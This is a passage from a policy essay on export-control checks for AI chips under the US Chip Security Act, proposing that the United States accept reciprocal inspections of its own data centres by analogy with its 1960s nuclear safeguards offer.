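Transformer presents distrust among foreign governments as a risk but does not name any that have refused tracked chips. A government in the Gulf, India or Southeast Asia that trusts the software could still object to the checks, because the United States would decide who inspects data centres on that government's territory and what counts as proof. Unlike IAEA safeguards, the June amendment gives a buyer's government no right to reject individual inspectors, although the government could use its own laws to keep auditors out.

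The drafters expected some conflict of this kind. Commerce would have to explain how its rules would work in countries whose laws protect privacy or require data to stay in the country, and be flexible where those laws required it. It could also set different checks for different regions. A country that objected to American auditors might then accept timed signals, and one that objected to signals leaving its data centres might accept audits by a company that both governments trusted.

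Singapore has instead used its own courts, charging three men with fraud, reportedly over chips smuggled to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Local enforcement avoids the sovereignty problem, but Washington has to rely on the other government's willingness to investigate its own traders.

The bill's supporters also offer buyers the prospect of easier access to chips in return. The original text said better checks could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for more countries. CAIS Action Fund argues that without tracking, the US government must choose between tolerating smuggling and refusing sales to whole regions. Easier access would benefit a country such as Malaysia, whose honest buyers suffer from its reputation as a smuggling route. However, the June amendment only asks Commerce to recommend looser controls where it sees fit, so a buyer would accept the checks before knowing what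 it would gain.

### Unequal treatment

The Act gives foreign buyers grounds for a complaint like the one West Germany and Japan made about nuclear inspections. A Malaysian cloud company would have to show where its chips were, while a competitor in Ohio with the same chips would not. The public argument has mostly been about cost, hidden access and lost sales. CAIS Action Fund answers seven objections to the Act, none of which is about American data centres not being checked.

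The Act would also treat companies in the same foreign city differently depending on who owns them. An American-owned data centre in Kuala Lumpur could qualify to vouch for its own chips if Commerce was satisfied with its control over them, but Commerce would first have to judge a Malaysian-owned company reliable. The difference was larger in the earlier July 2025 draft, which let only American companies and their subsidiaries vouch for their own chips.

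Washington can defend the asymmetry by arguing that export controls exist to keep chips out of certain countries, and chips in the United States are outside those countries. As with nuclear safeguards, this argument explains the purpose of the checks but does not reduce the Malaysian company's extra paperwork or address its worries about secrecy.

American chip companies also complain of unequal treatment. They fear that a foreign rival could sell chips without tracking. Transformer names Huawei as the likely beneficiary, though it judged Huawei's chips to be far behind in quality and quantity. The June amendment would require Commerce to compare foreign and American chips every year. Commerce could waive the checks, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found that they put too heavy a burden on American companies, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other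 export powers were inadequate. Foreign data centres would have no such procedure for complaints about unequal treatment compared with their American competitors.

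## What a reciprocal offer on AI chips could achieve

A reciprocal offer would commit the United States to accept on its own territory the checks it asks of foreign buyers. Several writers have proposed duties for the countries that make and export AI chips, but as part of an agreement among many states. Johnson's offer was a promise by a single government, made while the treaty was still being negotiated. How a similar promise on chips would work is therefore largely conjecture, and the 1980 nuclear agreement is the best guide.

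### Exporters' duties in existing proposals

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the chip exporters, the United States and its democratic allies, begin by regulating the most advanced AI systems on their own territory to common safety standards. They would also share the benefits of AI with other member countries and coordinate their export controls. Experts from an intergovernmental body could inspect each member's compliance, or the members could assess one another. A member that did not comply could lose access to advanced chips and AI software, but this threat would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design many of the best chips.

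Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would set standards and eventually inspect data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. Members would also have to meet those standards themselves and track their own chips. Belfield thinks a register could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Belfield expects critics to say, as they do of the NPT, that the agreement sets up an "unfair divide" between states.

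A more drastic plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the leading states most of all. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone could use to train an AI model and enforce the cap by tracking chips and checking their use. American data centres would be among the main places to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not whether governments would agree to the proposals.

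*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends something closer to what Washington could do alone. Governments would start tracking AI chips at home as well as abroad, and would require large computing companies to report where their data centres are. But the companies would report to their own regulators, so a foreign government would still have to rely on what Washington told it.

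### Eligible data centres

As in Johnson's offer, every site should be open to inspection unless there is a security reason to close it, because an exporter that chose which sites to show would be unconvincing. It is harder to decide how small a site must be to fall outside the offer.

Which chips a reciprocal offer would need to cover depends on its purpose. If the aim is equal treatment and a Malaysian cloud company has to account for 500 chips, a competitor in Ohio with 500 chips would have to do the same. An agreement on large training runs could leave out both companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Above that size, other countries could check for themselves whether the United States had left a site off its list.

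A compromise could be modeled on the 1977 protocol. Every American site with export-controlled chips would keep accounts of them and answer location checks, but inspectors would visit only some sites, mostly large ones.

Inspectors would also need a record of which chips should be in a building. Avellar points out that an inspection is of little use without one. Exported chips have licence applications and shipping documents, but these show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are in its racks now. Chips sold within the United States have no export papers, so the country would need a domestic register before it could offer foreign inspectors much to inspect. The Commerce Department already requires certain pre-approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could use the same form for a domestic register.

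The inspectors should choose which sites to visit, as the IAEA does. They could draw lots, which would be fairer than the IAEA's method of rotating among comparable plants. No American company could complain that the inspectors had singled it out, and a company that had just been inspected could not relax, because it might be drawn again.

### Inspectors and their budget

No international agency inspects data centres, and a new one would take years to become useful. The IAEA had existed for more than thirteen years before it had a model agreement for inspections under the NPT.

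Private auditors could start sooner. Avellar suggests that the Commerce Department accredit them to check exported chips, and the same firms could also check chips in the United States. If a firm used the same checklist in Kuala Lumpur and Ohio, the audited companies in both places would bear about the same burden. But the firm would depend on the US government for its accreditation in both places, and the Malaysian government would learn about Ohio only what the US government chose to share.

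Officials from buyers' governments could inspect American sites themselves. Malaysian officials, for example, could inspect a data centre in Ohio. O'Keefe notes that the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, both use reviews by fellow members. This would be the most literal form of reciprocity, but American companies would probably resist it, as West German companies disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors. Both sides might accept a private auditor accompanied by an observer from a buyer country. Whoever did the inspections, the offer would need a rule like Article 3 of the nuclear agreement, which requires the same procedures in the United States as elsewhere.

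Lack of money reduced the IAEA's inspections in the United States more than any legal clause did, and O'Keefe expects funding to be a problem for AI too. The sums are small compared with the industry's spending. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, reports that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in a single year. An inspection budget of $100 million would be about 0.015 per cent of that. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections, provided the rules covered only large-scale AI development.

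Paying for inspections can also bring influence over them. When the United States paid for the inspection of its surplus weapons material, it gained influence over which sites the IAEA inspected. A fixed fee on each chip, paid into a fund that the inspectors controlled, would avoid this problem. The fee should be the same for chips used in the United States and chips used abroad, or it would create a new inequality.

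### Secrets

Inspectors can check where chips are without seeing what the chips compute. They mainly need to read serial numbers, compare them with the register and confirm that the machines work. Belfield would limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest watching installed chips with tamper-resistant cameras, provided the pictures reveal nothing about the computations.

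A visitor could still learn how a company cools and connects its machines, which a competitor would like to know. Baker argues that states have accepted more sensitive disclosures. Almost all have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The locations of the biggest AI data centres are also hardly secret. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

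The offer may not persuade industry. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, because they feared for their trade secrets. An offer could give both sides the protections in the nuclear agreement, such as the right to reject individual inspectors. The June amendment to the Chip Security Act would not give buyers' governments that right, so they would gain from the offer even before any inspection in Ohio.

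### Exclusion and withdrawal

The national security exclusion would be much harder to apply to chips than to reactors. The American military made its plutonium in separate plants, so the government could exclude whole buildings and leave most of the civil industry open to inspection. A commercial data centre can run a chatbot and defence work on the same chips, and the mix can change within hours. If a single defence customer were enough to exclude a site, the offer could leave out many of the largest cloud data centres.

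A narrower rule would exclude only the rooms or racks that a company reserves for defence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, because inspection there would be much harder. The United States could also publish the total number of chips it excluded each year, as the Johnson administration told reporters how many reactors it was leaving out. The figure would show other governments whether the exclusion covered a small part of the industry or most of it.

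The right to withdraw sites would also matter more for chips than for reactors. A reactor stays where it is, but a company can move chips by lorry, or move the work to another data centre without touching the chips. If the aim were only to equalise burdens, the United States could keep a right to withdraw sites for security reasons, as long as it announced each withdrawal and the number of chips involved. But an agreement that limited training would not work with such a right, because a company or government could take a site off the list just before starting a forbidden training run.

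### A modest offer and a strong one

| | Modest offer | Strong offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | All with export-controlled chips | The largest training sites |
| What inspectors learn | Where the chips are | How the chips are used |
| Main methods | Timed signals, stock lists, a few visits | Inspectors on site, cameras, power measurements, repeated computations |
| Readiness | About a year, by Avellar's estimate for exported chips | Some methods still need development |
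| Main purpose | Equal burdens, less smuggling | Verifying a future limit on training |

Under the modest offer, chips in the United States would undergo the same location checks that Congress is about to require for exported chips. This would need separate legislation or the companies' consent.

These checks would also help catch smugglers who buy chips in the United States and ship them abroad. A chip registered in Ohio could no longer reply quickly to a nearby server once it had been shipped abroad, and someone could ask the owner where it had gone. IAEA inspections of American power stations had no comparable benefit. Washington therefore has its own reason to check chips at home, even if no foreign buyer asks it to.

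The strong offer would let inspectors examine what the largest sites compute. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system they consider technically sufficient. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Cameras would guard against tampering, and separate instruments would measure power and network traffic. Inspectors would also repeat some of the computations the company had declared and compare the results. The operator would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not verify.

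This goes far beyond what the United States asks of buyers, so it would not be strictly reciprocal. Inspectors would also have little to verify at present, because no treaty limits how American companies train AI models. Nuclear inspections in the United States have the same weakness. A trial at one or two sites could still show whether the methods work and how much they slow the company down.

### How many visits would be enough

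Suppose the United States declares N data centres, d of them are breaking a rule, and inspectors choose n at random. The probability that they visit at least one of the offenders is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. The fraction is the chance that every chosen site is innocent.

If 5 of 200 sites are in breach and inspectors visit 3, the chance that they miss all 5 is (195 × 194 × 193) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198), or about 93 per cent. They would find a breach about 7 per cent of the time. These numbers are close to those of the nuclear offer, since in 1986 the IAEA inspected three American plants from a list that had started with more than 200.

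| Sites visited, out of 200 | Chance of finding a breach if 5 sites are in breach | Chance if 1 site is in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 41% | 10% |
| 60 | 84% | 30% |
| 90 | 95% | 45% |

To match the IAEA's planning goal of a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to visit 74 to 90 of the 200 data centres if five were in breach. If only one were in breach, which might be all a government needed to hide one forbidden training run, they would have to visit at least 180.

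The formula also assumes that an inspector who visits an offender always notices the violation. If inspectors noticed only half the time, 60 visits would catch at least one of the five offenders about 56 per cent of the time instead of 84. The Super Micro case shows how an operator might fool inspectors. According to Avellar, the accused allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas of servers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

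Sampling works much better when there are many faulty items. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in every thousand finished chips would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. A treaty inspectorate would therefore do best to visit every large site and randomly sample the chips inside. If only 20 of the 200 sites were big enough for a forbidden training run, visiting all 20 would take a third of the effort of 60 random visits.

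Sampling would not find a data centre that was missing from the list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, which traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites with satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings, but says inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater or otherwise well hidden and closely guarded. Aarne and Petrie also think it would be very hard to prove that a government had no secret data centres.

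Three visits a year could still be worth making, because they could show a Malaysian company that its American competitors put up with the same inconvenience, and show American companies that the inconvenience is bearable. But they would be far too few for Washington to present them as proof that American companies were obeying a limit.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Some American AI companies are about to have outside auditors anyway. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring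 in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They may also start before the standards exist. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

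These audits would be a poor base for the modest offer. They cover the safety of models but not the location of chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which O'Keefe lists among the four largest cloud providers, did not sign. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. A foreign government would have no say in which sites the auditor visited and no right to see the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but a foreign buyer would naturally ask the same question.

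The accord is more useful for a strong version. An auditor who checks how a company monitors its training runs has to learn how those runs work and what records they leave, which an inspector verifying a limit on training would also need to know. The audits will produce arrangements for letting outsiders into an AI company, such as confidentiality terms and security vetting. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could add a count of chips at one or two sites to the auditor's work. To make this a reciprocal offer, they would have to let someone else choose the sites and let buyers' governments see the findings.

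The American nuclear offer also began small, with four reactors that the United States opened to inspection in 1962. But those inspectors worked for an international agency from the start, while the accord's auditors will work for the companies.

### What the United States could gain

The offer would address the complaint of unequal treatment at a lower cost than the nuclear offer did. The IAEA fully inspected only one American fuel factory at a time. Timed signals could cover every chip that has a suitable security feature and a network connection, and the servers would cost an estimated few million dollars a year. A Malaysian cloud company and its competitor in Ohio would then face the same routine check all the time.

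A reciprocal offer might also reduce suspicion of the checks. A foreign customer who fears a hidden switch would have some reason to feel reassured if Google and Meta accepted the same software in their own data centres. The reassurance would be limited, because an American company can expect better treatment from its own government if the software later changes.

A domestic trial would also show how many false alarms location checks produce at scale. False alarms are the chip industry's most reasonable worry. The United States has the most chips to test at home, and it can send someone to investigate a chip that doesn't respond without asking another government. Avellar sees export checks as a chance to test methods for later AI agreements, and the same argument applies at least as well to checks in the United States.

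Baker argues for starting small because each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones. Baker concludes that governments should first build a limited system for AI, with rules that let them expand it quickly. The inspection of American surplus weapons material in the 1990s supports this view, because it relied on an agreement written for power stations and fuel factories.

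The most important advantage of a chip offer over the reactor offer is that much of the computing power inspectors would need to check is in the United States. Unlike the NPT, which put no limits on American weapons, a treaty on advanced AI would have to limit the countries that lead in it. The Carnegie Endowment says the United States dominates the construction of AI data centres, so inspectors trained only in Malaysia or the Gulf would lack experience of the places that mattered most.

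### Where the nuclear comparison fails

West Germany and Japan were allies that could delay joining the NPT until they got better terms, but today's chip buyers have no treaty signature to withhold. A Malaysian company that dislikes location checks can buy less capable chips from Huawei or go without, and the US can sell that company's share to someone else. The buyers' weak position may be why unequal treatment has hardly come up in the debate over the Chip Security Act, and it gives Congress little reason to impose a new burden on American companies.

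That could change if the United States wanted something from buyers that it could not impose on them. O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans both need many governments to adopt common rules, and Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent limits on their access to chips. A government that had to regulate its own AI companies in return for chips would have more to bargain with than a company that was only buying them.

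China, by contrast, objects to being denied advanced chips, and a visit to an Ohio data centre would not change that. Belfield thinks China's objections to the export controls, along with general hostility and American fears of Chinese espionage, could keep it out of an international AI agency. Johnson's offer likewise did not win over India and Brazil, which objected to what the NPT would stop them from building. Washington is also unlikely to invite Chinese inspectors into the data centres where American companies train their best models, unless China opens its own under a treaty that limits both countries.

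American politics might prevent even a modest offer. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, urges particular attention to unintended consequences in any agreement that could limit American AI, because countries are competing for technological superiority as they did in the Cold War. Officials who take this view would want a wide security exclusion. They could argue that nearly every large data centre affects national security, and this argument would be stronger than the same argument about power stations in 1967.

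Chips are easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because many stages of their production depend on one to three companies, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield. But chips are harder to inspect. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and spent fuel contains physical evidence of what happened in the reactor, whereas a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same afterwards as one that has processed insurance claims. O'Keefe adds that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so strict controls on them would disrupt much more ordinary business.

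Washington could copy Johnson and promise to accept checks only once buyers had accepted them, which would protect it from making a concession for nothing. But IAEA inspectors did not enter an American plant under Johnson's offer until 1981, more than thirteen years after the speech, and advanced AI chips go out of date within a few years. After a similar delay, hardly any of the chips now in American data centres would still be worth inspecting.
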